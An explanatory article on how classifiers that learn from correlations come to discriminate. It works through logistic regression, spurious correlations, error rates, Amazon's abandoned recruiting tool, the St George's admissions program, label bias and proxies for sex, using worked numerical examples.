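# How AI systems that learn from correlations come to discriminate: recruiting tools that penalise women and text classifiers that mark Jewish or gay identities as negative

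## How a program learns to judge people and texts from past examples

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when automated systems treat groups of people unequally without justification. Employers use these systems to rank job applications, and websites use them to decide which comments to hide. Most of them derive their rules from large collections of past cases rather than following rules that a person wrote, and much of the discrimination arises from learning this way.

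Protected characteristics are traits on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, religion and sexual orientation. A system can treat groups differently without anyone intending it if it learns from examples in which the groups already fare differently. This happens because learning algorithms exist to pick up statistical patterns, as Hardt (2014) points out in *How big data is unfair*, and social bias is one of the patterns they will find.

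Two cases of discrimination by AI systems came to light in 2017 and 2018. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported that specialists at Amazon had found a bias against women in an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. In the other case, text classifiers scored harmless sentences such as "I'm a Jew" and "I am a gay man" as negative or toxic. Both cases are easier to understand after seeing how a very small program learns from examples.

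### A score for a film review

Suppose a company wants a program that reads film reviews and estimates whether each one is favourable. The company starts with reviews that people have already marked "positive" or "negative". These reviews are the training data, and each mark is a label. The program uses features, which are properties of the input that it can count or check, such as how many times "enjoyable" occurs or whether there is an exclamation mark. A program that turns features into a category or a score is called a classifier.

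Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It gives each feature a weight, which is above zero if the feature counts towards "positive" and below zero if it counts against. To score a review, the program multiplies the value of each feature (x) by its weight (w), adds up the products, and adds a constant b. Machine-learning researchers call b the bias term, or the intercept; this sense of "bias" is unrelated to prejudice.

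z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The sum z can be any number at all. The logistic function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The probability approaches 1 as the sum increases and 0 as it becomes more negative.

In *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) use six features to score a short film review, assuming that training has already fixed the weights. The reviewer finds the film hokey and second-rate but enjoys it anyway.

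| Feature | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words found on a list of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Words found on a list of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| "No" appears (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Pronouns such as "I" and "you" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Exclamation mark appears | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Length (natural logarithm of 66 words and marks) | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |
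| Bias term | | | 0.1 |
| Sum (z) | | | 0.83 |

The logistic function converts 0.83 to 0.70. This score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the review is positive.

Many text classifiers give every word in the vocabulary its own weight instead of using word lists. They represent a text by how often each word occurs, regardless of order. Modern systems, including large language models (models trained on vast amounts of text to continue it), are much larger and build their own features, whereas older systems relied on a designer for them. But the parts are related, and Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as a stack of logistic regressions. The advantage of the small model is that anyone can read its weights.

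### How training sets the weights

Nobody types the weights in. Training usually starts with all of them at zero and corrects them one example at a time. The program scores an example, compares the score with the label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (label − score) × value of the feature

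The learning rate is a small number that controls the size of the step. Jurafsky and Martin work through the first step for a simplified version of their review, with three positive words, two negative words and the label "positive", which counts as 1. All the weights start at zero, so the score is 0.5, which is 0.5 below the label. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for positive words rises to 0.15 and the weight for negative words to 0.10.

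The second number looks wrong. Words like "hokey" now count in a film's favour only because they appeared in a review with a positive label. More examples will normally correct this, since negative words mostly appear in negative reviews. But the program makes that correction without using the meaning of "hokey", because the rule for changing a weight uses only a label, a score and a count.

When a model's only feature is a single word, the weight it will learn can be calculated exactly. In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, 100 mention the director Steven Spielberg. Of these, 80 are positive and 20 negative, so the odds of a positive label are 4 to 1. The other 900 split evenly, so their odds are 1 to 1. The weight for "Spielberg" settles at the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, ln(4/1), or about 1.39. In a model with many words, each weight also depends on the others,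 but it still depends only on which words and labels occur together.

A weight of 1.39 for the word "Spielberg" multiplies the odds of "positive" by four wherever the name appears. A review that would score 0.30 without the name scores 0.63 with it, even if the writer mentions Spielberg only to say that the film is nothing like his films.

Real classifiers learn to treat names and neutral words as signs of praise or criticism. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) fitted a logistic regression to sentences from film reviews and examined the words with the largest weights. The positive words included "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also "animated" and "spielberg". Among the negative words, "seagal", from the actor Steven Seagal, had a larger weight than "failure".

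A standard safeguard against such weights is regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without it, a word that happens to occur in only a few texts, all with the same label, would get a very high weight. The penalty works well against such flukes, but a pattern that runs through thousands of examples will mostly survive it.

### Why a word goes with a label

A word correlates with a label when texts that contain the word have the label more often, or less often, than texts without the word. Researchers who study cause and effect distinguish several ways this can happen.

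A word may be correlated with a label because it affects the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example of "not". Removing it from "not good" changes the meaning from negative to positive, so a classifier needs the word as much as a human reader does and would be less accurate if it ignored it.

"Spielberg" is different because the name and the praise have a common cause, the film. Reviews of Spielberg's films mention his name, and they tend to be favourable because many of his films are good. The name itself does not make a review favourable, and replacing it with another director's would not change the verdict.

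The way data is gathered can also create a correlation that does not exist in the world. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) imagine a dataset that includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 1,000 horror films and 1,000 romantic comedies, and that half of each are good. Romantic comedies are popular, so 400 of the 500 good ones and 400 of the 500 bad ones reach 100 reviews. Horror has a smaller audience, so only 100 of the good films and 10 of the bad ones do. In the dataset, 91 per cent of horror films are good, compared with 50 per cent of romantic comedies. A classifier trained on it will give the word "zombie" a positive weight, even though genre and quality were unrelated among all 2,000 films.

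A correlation often has more than one of these sources. Joshi and his co-authors discuss a task in which a program must decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Negation matters to that decision, but the people paid to write the examples often created contradictions by adding a "not", which made the word a better predictor in the training data than it is in ordinary language.

The training data alone do not show which of these explanations is right. The weight of 1.39 for "Spielberg" came from four counts: 80, 20, 450 and 450. A word of real praise, a famous name or a careless method of collection could each produce the same counts, and therefore the same weight.

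Ordinary testing does not help much either. Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the collection it learned from, and Wang and Culotta observe that these contain the same correlations. A weight on a director's name may even improve the test result, because the texts on which it causes errors, such as a negative review of a Spielberg film, are rare.

To separate the explanations, someone has to ask what would have happened if the text had been different. Joshi and colleagues measure this with the probability of necessity. Among texts that contain a word and carry a given label, this is the probability that the correct label changes when the word is swapped for another that fits the context. They put it at zero for "Titanic" in a film review, while it is high for "not". The altered texts are not in the training data, so a person has to write or at least judge them.

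Wang and Culotta tried to separate genuine predictors from spurious ones using existing data. They matched sentences that were alike except for one word. "Under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, which suggests that the name was not what made them positive. They then used such matches to train a second classifier to identify spurious words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.66 and 0.82. The existing data were therefore of some help, but people first had to sort 200 to 300 words by hand, and the classifier still made many mistakes.

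Veitch and colleagues argue that whether a dependence counts as spurious is a judgement the analyst has to make for each use. A film's genre might be reasonable to take into account for one purpose but not for another. The same is true of a job applicant's features, where much more is at stake.

### Thresholds and two kinds of error

To act on a score, people need a threshold, the score above which the system does something. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a lesson for programmers, describes a spam filter that gives one email a score of 0.99 and another 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. Where to set the threshold depends on whether it is worse to lose a real email or to let spam through.

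The names of the two mistakes can confuse, because "positive" here does not mean "favourable". A positive case is one in which the thing that the classifier looks for is present. For a spam filter, spam is positive. For a program that hides toxic comments, a toxic comment is positive and a harmless one is negative. Suppose such a program goes through 1,000 comments, with these (invented) results:

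| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that the program wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. Raising the threshold generally lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, because the program flags fewer comments, both harmless and toxic.

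Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 93.5 per cent in this example. It is a poor measure when one kind of case is rare. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a pie company that wants to find the 100 tweets about its pies among a million. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" would be 99.99 per cent accurate but find none of the 100.

The two error rates are more informative, but they are also averages, which can hide differences between groups. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless comments mention a particular religion, and 20 of the 45 wrongly flagged comments are among those 50. The false positive rate is then 40 per cent for comments that mention the religion and about 3 per cent for the rest. A company that looked only at the overall rate of 5 per cent would miss this difference.

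Too much weight on the religion's name is enough to produce a gap like this, because every comment that contains the name then starts closer to the threshold, including comments in which people describe themselves. Wang and Culotta note that words for ethnic groups can become associated with toxic comments because those groups are often harassed, not because the words are toxic. Definitions of fairness conflict over how large a gap a fair system may have, and in which of the two rates.

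In hiring, the error that hurts an applicant is usually a false negative, where the program ranks a suitable candidate too low for an interview. A weight that counts against women will cause this error for some suitable women. The false negative rate is much harder to measure than the error rate for comments, because an employer rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, while anyone can reread a comment and decide whether it was harmless.

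## Amazon's recruiting tool and the problem of learning from past hiring

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from one Reuters report of October 2018. Dastin based it on the accounts of five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems, so the report rests on what these people remembered and chose to tell, not on the code or the data.

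### The Reuters account

Amazon began the work in 2014, when it was about to hire on a very large scale. It set up a team, which grew to about a dozen people, in its Edinburgh engineering hub and asked them for software that could search the web quickly and spot people worth recruiting. One of the five sources said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those.

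The team built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The models learned patterns from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. They gave little weight to skills common among IT applicants, such as knowing various programming languages, and favoured candidates who used verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

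By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The programs marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but the models might still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. Executives lost hope in the project, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

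The sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and that its results were close to random by the time Amazon shut it down. It would have been useless to the company even if it had treated men and women alike.

Amazon replied that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", and did not elaborate. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied on the rankings alone. Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. Both accounts can be true if "evaluate" means deciding on a particular applicant. Dastin's report identifies no woman who lost a job because of the tool, and there may have been none.

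Amazon kept a much reduced version of the tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles, and one source said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, this time with a focus on diversity. Amazon still uses machine learning in recruitment and lists reducing potential bias among its aims.

The penalty could have been a full star or a small fraction of one, and it could have affected most of the 500 models or only a few. More importantly, nobody has said what the labels were. They might have been "hired", "interviewed" or "did well in the job", or the models might have treated every past applicant as an example of what to look for. The word "women's" could get a negative weight in any of these set-ups, but for different reasons.

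### Why a shortage of women does not itself create a penalty

Most retellings attribute the tool's bias to the résumés it learned from, most of which came from men. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated*, a summary by a campaign group, says instead that the tool learned from Amazon's previous hiring decisions and chose men because the company had mostly hired men. The Reuters report, its only source, mentions résumés submitted to the company but no hiring decisions.

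Thomas Lumley, a professor of biostatistics, addressed this explanation the day after the Reuters story. In *Carefully taught*, Lumley (2018) pointed out that a model of this kind should be estimating the probability that an applicant is accepted, which is affected by human bias but not by the overall numbers of men and women.

Suppose a company has 10,000 old résumés, labelled "hired" or "not hired", and 400 of them contain the word "women's".

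| | Résumés | Hired | Not hired | Odds of being hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal hiring** | | | | |
| With "women's" | 400 | 40 | 360 | 0.111 |
| Without | 9,600 | 960 | 8,640 | 0.111 |
| **Unequal hiring** | | | | |
| With "women's" | 400 | 20 | 380 | 0.053 |
| Without | 9,600 | 960 | 8,640 | 0.111 |

If the word is the model's only feature, its weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two odds, as it was for "Spielberg" in the film reviews. If the company hired 10 per cent of both groups, the ratio is 1 and the weight is ln(1) = 0, so the word doesn't change anyone's score, even though it appears on only one résumé in 25. If the company hired 5 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, the ratio is 0.474 and the weight is about −0.75. An applicant who would otherwise score 0.30 then scores 0.17.

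So a model learns a penalty from labels of this kind only if outcomes were unequal, and unequal outcomes can have more than one cause. Recruiters may have been prejudiced. But people also tend to list student clubs when they have little work experience, and a company may hire fewer beginners. Men who ran a chess club rarely write "men's chess club", so only the women's résumés would carry a word that marks them as beginners. If the model also had a good measure of experience, that measure could account for most of the difference, and the weight on "women's" would shrink towards zero.

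Research on other datasets supports the arithmetic. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that having few members of a disadvantaged group in the training data had no clear effect on fairness as long as their labels were right. When the labels were even weakly biased against the group, adding more of its members could reduce fairness, and leaving them out of the training data altogether was sometimes better for the group. A company that responded to a story like Amazon's by collecting more women's résumés, with the same unfair decisions attached, could therefore do harm.

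Small numbers do, however, make estimates unreliable. Suppose that one of the 500 models was trained on only 40 résumés with the word "women's", and that the company's true hiring rate was 10 per cent for everybody. The company would hire four of the 40 on average. By chance, it would hire two or fewer about 22 per cent of the time, which would give the word a weight of −0.75 or lower. It would hire six or more about 21 per cent of the time, which would give the word a positive weight.

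Luck is less likely to even out for very rare terms. If only five past applicants went to a certain women's college, there is a 59 per cent chance that the company hired none of them, even if it gave them the same chance as everyone else. If it hired none, the college's name appears only on the résumés of rejected applicants. In a pool made up mostly of men, the names of women's colleges are likely to be rare. Two of these colleges could therefore have got negative weights without any recruiter being biased against them, although the same bad luck would affect small colleges of every kind.

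### Searching for people who resemble past applicants

A shortage of women is enough to produce a penalty in one set-up, where software is asked to find résumés that look like the ones in its training data. Two days after the Reuters story, Rachel Goodman, then a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (2018) that such software is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

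A model like this does not compare people the company hired with people it turned down. It compares the company's own résumés with a wider pool, such as profiles of engineers on the web. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "women's" appears on 2 per cent of the company's résumés and on 8 per cent of profiles in the wider pool. A simple score for resemblance gives each word the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares, here ln(0.02/0.08), or ln(0.25), which is about −1.39. (Logistic regression works with odds instead of shares, and would give about −1.45.)

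This penalty is almost twice as large as the one from unequal hiring, and it arises without any unfair decision, just because few women applied in the past. If the company had hired applicants with and without the word at the same rate, the word would also appear on 2 per cent of the résumés of the people it hired, and the weight would be the same.

Amazon's tool plausibly worked like this, since it was meant to find candidates on the web. Those people had never applied to Amazon, so the company had no decisions about them to learn from and could easily have used resemblance to past candidates instead. But the models gave little weight to skills that IT applicants share, whereas a model comparing Amazon's engineers with the general public would have given those skills a lot of weight. This suggests that the models compared IT people with each other, either successful applicants with unsuccessful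 ones or Amazon's applicants with other engineers. Goodman states as fact that Amazon trained the software on its own engineers' résumés, but Dastin's sources said only that the résumés came from people who had applied.

### Chance correlations among 50,000 terms

The near-random results point to the further problem of chance correlations. Researchers commonly call a correlation statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. This test is reasonable for a single term, but if a model tests 50,000 terms that have nothing to do with success, about 2,500 of them will pass.

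The problem gets worse when there are more terms than résumés. A model for one kind of job in one city may have had only a few thousand past résumés to learn from, though Dastin gives no figure. With 50,000 weights to adjust, a model can usually match every label in a set of that size, even if the labels are random. In that case, it would be perfect on the old résumés but no better than chance on new ones. Researchers call this overfitting, and it would explain why the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

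A model with many terms can still work well. The résumé-screening program studied by Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, had over a million features for each application and only several hundred thousand applications to learn from. Its designers penalised large weights and checked the model against résumés it had not learned from, and it worked well. If Amazon's models did overfit, the cause was how the team trained them or how few examples they had, not simply the use of 50,000 terms.

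Chance is also a poor explanation for the direction of the errors. Accidental weights should favour women about as often as men, at least for terms that are not very rare. But the sources described penalties for "women's" and for two women's colleges, and a preference for verbs that men use more. A real pattern in the data is more likely than three accidents in the same direction. Accidents are still possible, especially since people who look for signs of sex bias among thousands of odd weights will remember the ones that fit.

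You often cannot tell from a single weight whether a model has learned a fluke or a real pattern in past hiring. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, mention a press account of another résumé-screening model, in which the two features that counted most in an applicant's favour were being named Jared and having played lacrosse at high school. Either could be a fluke, but lacrosse may have been correlated with a social background that helped people get hired. If so, the model had correctly learned a pattern that the employer would not want to repeat.

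### When the labels repeat the recruiters' judgement

An employer wants to predict how well someone will do the job, but what it usually has on file is recruiters' past decisions. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) defines label bias as occurring when labels systematically diverge from the outcome that matters, and its main examples are hiring decisions and evaluators' ratings.

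Biased hiring could have produced the unequal half of the table above. Suppose that 20 per cent of applicants in each group would have been good at the job, but recruiters hired half of the good applicants whose résumés lacked the word "women's" and only a quarter of those whose résumés had it. The hiring rates are then 10 and 5 per cent, and the weight is −0.75. That weight is right for predicting what recruiters would do, but the correct weight for predicting who would be good at the job is zero. Testing on held-back résumés will not expose the mistake, because the same recruiters supplied those labels too.

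The same problem had arisen at a British medical school three decades before the Amazon story. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how a computer program used for the first round of selection at St George's Hospital Medical School in London came to discriminate. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote the program to save work and to remove inconsistencies in how staff picked applicants for interview. He studied how they made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90 to 95 per cent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

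The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program lowered the chance of an interview for women and people from racial minorities, whatever their academic record. Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the school's 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

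Lowry and Macpherson insist that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was already in the system. They add that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve per cent of its students had names that did not sound European, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and this made Lowry and Macpherson worry about other schools. The program did put the panel's preferences in writing, where somebody could find them, but many of the staff never looked, and those who knew about the bias did not report it.

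The St George's case is better evidence for label bias than the Amazon case, because a public body investigated it and we know both the standard the program had to match and its effect on applicants. A person tuned the St George's program to fit the panel's choices, whereas a learning algorithm like Amazon's would have done the fitting itself. Matching a biased panel 95 per cent of the time has much the same result either way.

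Using a better label, such as job performance, doesn't solve the problem, because an employer has that information only for the people it hired. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If recruiters rejected nearly all the women who applied, no algorithm can determine from the employer's data how those women would have performed.

Missing outcomes can also favour the group that suffered discrimination, as Rambachan and Roth (2019) describe in *Bias In, Bias Out*. Suppose that managers score applicants out of 100 on something that is never recorded, such as how they come across in person, and that men's and women's scores are both spread evenly over the whole scale. Biased managers hire men who score above 60 and women who score above 70, so the men they hire average 80 and the women 85. An algorithm trained on these employees' performance, without the original scores, will predict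 that women perform better and will recommend more of them than an unbiased manager would have hired. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

Whether an algorithm passes on human bias depends on the label it learns to predict. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) contrasts an algorithm of the sort described above with one that learns from all applicants and predicts whether the human would accept or reject them, which passes the bias on. In the paper's mathematical model, firms in a strongly discriminatory environment do better over time, on average, with the algorithm that passes on the bias, so the profit motive alone cannot be relied on to remove it.

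Researchers have tried to correct for biased labels by giving some examples more weight than others, or by adjusting how the model counts its errors. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* notes that these methods need strong assumptions about how the bias arose. The paper proposes describing each applicant by criteria that experts have drawn up for the job, so that the model has fewer irrelevant details to associate with the recruiters' preferences.

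### A biased record that led to better hiring

An algorithm trained on biased decisions may be less biased than the people who made them. Cowgill tested this at a large company that was hiring software engineers, the kind of job for which Amazon's tool failed. The company trained its model on four years of applications. It labelled past applicants as successes if it had made them an offer, and labelled those whom recruiters had never interviewed as failures. A model trained on such labels could copy the recruiters' habits, and the designers took no steps to correct for this.

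The model scored about 40,000 new applicants and approved about 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 per cent. Each of the 800 was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, either to a guaranteed interview or to the usual review by human recruiters. Neither the candidates nor the interviewers knew about the experiment, so they could not treat the model's choices differently.

Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and about a fifth withdrew. The remaining 30 per cent or so were candidates whom the model selected but the recruiters would have rejected, most often for a lack of qualifications. Of these, 37 per cent passed their interviews. They were 14 per cent more likely to pass and get an offer than candidates whom both the model and the recruiters had selected, and 18 per cent more likely to accept. Those who were hired were also more productive,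 by a modest but useful 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, as measured by how much computer code they added and removed.

The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people without a referral from an employee. Cowgill's paper is a draft and leaves some comparisons blank, including how much better the model's candidates did than those only the recruiters chose. Its random assignment still makes it much stronger evidence of how a résumé-screening model affects hiring than anything known about Amazon.

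Cowgill's explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent. They sometimes interviewed the kind of candidates they usually turned down, perhaps because of their mood that day or because a different recruiter had the file. Those exceptions showed how such candidates performed.

A small version of his mathematical model shows how much inconsistency it takes. Suppose that recruiters repeatedly choose between one man and one woman, and that the woman would pass the interview 60 per cent of the time and the man 30 per cent. (These numbers are invented.) The recruiters prefer men, but they pick the woman in a share q of cases. The records show only who got an offer, so the algorithm estimates the success of each group as follows:

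women: q × 0.6

men: (1 − q) × 0.3

If q is 0.4, the estimates are 0.24 for women and 0.18 for men. The algorithm will choose the woman every time, which is better than the recruiters did. If q is 0.2, the estimates are 0.12 and 0.24, and it will choose the man every time, which is worse than the recruiters, who picked the woman in one case out of five. The algorithm switches from choosing the man to choosing the woman when q rises above 1/3. If the recruiters never pick the woman, the algorithm makes the same choices as they do.

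Even in the good case, the algorithm underrates women, because it rates them as a third more likely than men to pass when they are really twice as likely. If the interviewers also mark women down enough, no amount of inconsistency among recruiters will help. Cowgill acknowledges that historical bias on race or sex may be too consistent for an algorithm to overcome, while recruiters may vary enough in how they treat, say, college subjects.

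His model also implies that close agreement with past decisions, a common sign of quality, is a warning. An algorithm matches past decisions most closely when they were consistent, and it cannot correct consistent bias. The St George's program matched its panel very closely, and it was written partly to remove inconsistency. If the panel had sometimes let through applicants against its usual preferences, the program would have ended this.

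Cowgill also found that a negative weight does not show that a group was worse off with the algorithm than without it, because the recruiters might have penalised the same people more. So we cannot tell from the penalty on the word "women's" whether women would have fared worse under Amazon's tool than under its recruiters.

The other concerns people who look at a recommendation but make up their own minds. When Cowgill's recruiters judged the model's candidates without knowing its recommendation, they agreed with it on 60 per cent of those who had not withdrawn, compared with 85 per cent when they knew it. Amazon's recruiters may likewise have been influenced by the rankings more than they realised, even though they never relied on them alone. That influence can also help women. In field experiments on recruitment by Mallory Avery of Monash University and her co-authors, showing evaluators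 an AI tool's scores closed a gap in assessments that otherwise disadvantaged women.

### How the choice of algorithm changed who was selected

If inconsistency helps because it produces information about people whom recruiters usually pass over, an employer could also seek that information deliberately. Li and colleagues tested this idea on 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company, submitted between January 2016 and April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their résumés, and about one interview in ten led to a hire.

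The researchers first built a standard model, a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They trained it on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017 to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. They avoided two common industry shortcuts: predicting the recruiter's decision to interview, and counting everyone who was not interviewed as a failure. Both confuse the recruiter's decision with the applicant's quality, and Li and colleagues cite work by Rambachan and Roth showing that both tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

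Their second model made the same prediction but added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

Suppose that one applicant resembles hundreds of past candidates and has a predicted chance of 12 per cent, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point. Another has an unusual background and a predicted chance of 10 per cent, with an uncertainty of 5 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The second model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which gives them scores of about 14 and 20, so it selects the unusual applicant for interview. After every 100 applicants, both models updated their training data with the outcomes of the people they had chosen. As the second model learns more about a kind of applicant, the bonus for that kind shrinks. If such applicants turn out to be weak, the model stops choosing them.

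The researchers then compared the people whom each model would have chosen in 2018 and 2019 with those whom the recruiters did choose.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women among those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Selected applicants who were, or would be, hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

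The figures for women are a real-world test of the claim that a mostly male pool leads to a penalty. About two-thirds of these applicants were men, yet both models chose more women than the recruiters did. Women made up about a third of applicants, interviews and hires, so the records held no sign that they did worse. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13 per cent of applications but under 5 per cent of hires, and the standard model cut their share by more than half. This fits the arithmetic of the weights, which would lead a model to penalise a group for poor past outcomes and not merely for being in the minority.

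Those poor outcomes may have been unfair. The label was "hired", which depended on managers' judgement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect the managers' biases. They had performance ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the earlier period, too few to train a model on. They therefore claim that algorithms can serve the company better by its own standards.

The hiring rates for the two models are also estimates, because recruiters never interviewed most of the people the models would have picked. Li and colleagues inferred how those people would have done from similar applicants who did get an interview. The estimates would be wrong if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data do not record. The company happened to assign applicants to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check for this. If recruiters were good at spotting weaknesses, strict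 ones, who let few people through, should have ended up with better candidates than lenient ones, but they did not.

Li and colleagues also tried a quota that made the standard model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent, no better than the recruiters'. They think this happened because applications arrive continuously and the quota applied to each batch of 100. The model therefore had to take people from a group when few strong ones had applied, and pass over strong ones when there were many.

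Finally, they removed race, ethnicity and sex from the information available to the model with the uncertainty bonus. It still selected more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, but the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected fell from 24 to 14 per cent, while the share of Asian applicants rose from 43 to 63 per cent. When the model had data on race, it treated Asian applicants as familiar because most applicants were Asian. Without that data, their less common education and work histories made them appear unusual, so they received the bonus instead.

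## Why deleting the word "women's" does not hide gender

Amazon's edits could not guarantee that its programs would ignore an applicant's sex, because the rest of a résumé is full of clues to it.

### What makes a feature a proxy

A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic without naming it. Statistically, a word is a proxy for sex if the share of women among applicants who use it differs from the share among those who don't. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of postal codes, which are proxies for ethnicity in cities where ethnic groups live in separate neighbourhoods.

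Almost every feature is a proxy in this broad sense. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, points out that nearly any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated, so a ban on all proxies would rule out almost all classification. Some proxies are harmless. The result of a genetic test for sickle-cell anaemia is correlated with race, but it predicts the disease because of the gene, not the patient's race.

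The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whom Tschantz quotes, define proxy discrimination as a neutral-looking practice that is useful at least partly because it puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An auditor can check a model for this by training it twice, first without the applicants' sex as a feature and then with it. If a word's weight shrinks towards zero in the second model, the word was mostly standing in for sex. If the weight stays the same, the word predicts the label for some other reason.

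The name of a women's college almost always shows that an applicant is a woman, but it also shows where she was educated. If the college's graduates do no better or worse than similar women from mixed colleges, the name adds no useful information beyond her sex. If the college has an unusually good engineering course, the name is also evidence of her skill, and deleting it would hurt the college's graduates.

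Employment gaps are a harder case. Women have more of them because they more often take time off to raise children, but a long absence may also leave a programmer out of practice. If gaps predict worse job performance equally for men and women, they are more than a stand-in for sex. Using them would still disadvantage more women than men, and the employer would have to decide whether some retraining could solve the problem.

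A sport usually has little to do with writing software. Playing in a team might be a sign that someone cooperates well, but so might singing in a choir, and a model that rewards only the sports men play is probably rewarding sex or social background. Men may also use "executed" more often than women to describe the same work. But if senior engineers use the word more than junior ones, it is partly a sign of experience. We can't tell from Dastin's report which was true at Amazon.

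The check with two models can mislead because it only shows why a feature predicts the label. If recruiters marked down everyone with a career gap, gaps will keep their weight in the model even if they make no difference to performance. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes software that detects proxies in a model, but people still have to decide which uses of them are acceptable.

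### How weak clues add up

Several weak clues to an applicant's gender can together be strong evidence. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants are women, so the odds that an applicant is a woman are 1 to 9. Suppose also that five clues, such as a hobby or a turn of phrase, are each twice as common among women as among men, and occur independently within each group. Each clue found in an application doubles the odds, so all five raise them to 32 to 9, or a probability of about 78 per cent.

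| Clues on the résumé | Odds of a woman | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| 3 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 32 to 9 | 78% |

Together, the five clues multiply the odds by 32. A logistic regression gets the same result by adding a weight of ln(2), or about 0.69, for each clue, so an engineer who checked the weights would find none that stood out.

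The calculation assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that among people of the same gender, having one clue doesn't make another more likely. If two clues always appear together, the second adds no evidence. Having all five is also rare. If 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men have each clue, only about one woman in 3,000 has all five. But a résumé contains hundreds of words, and even the absence of a clue shifts the odds slightly.

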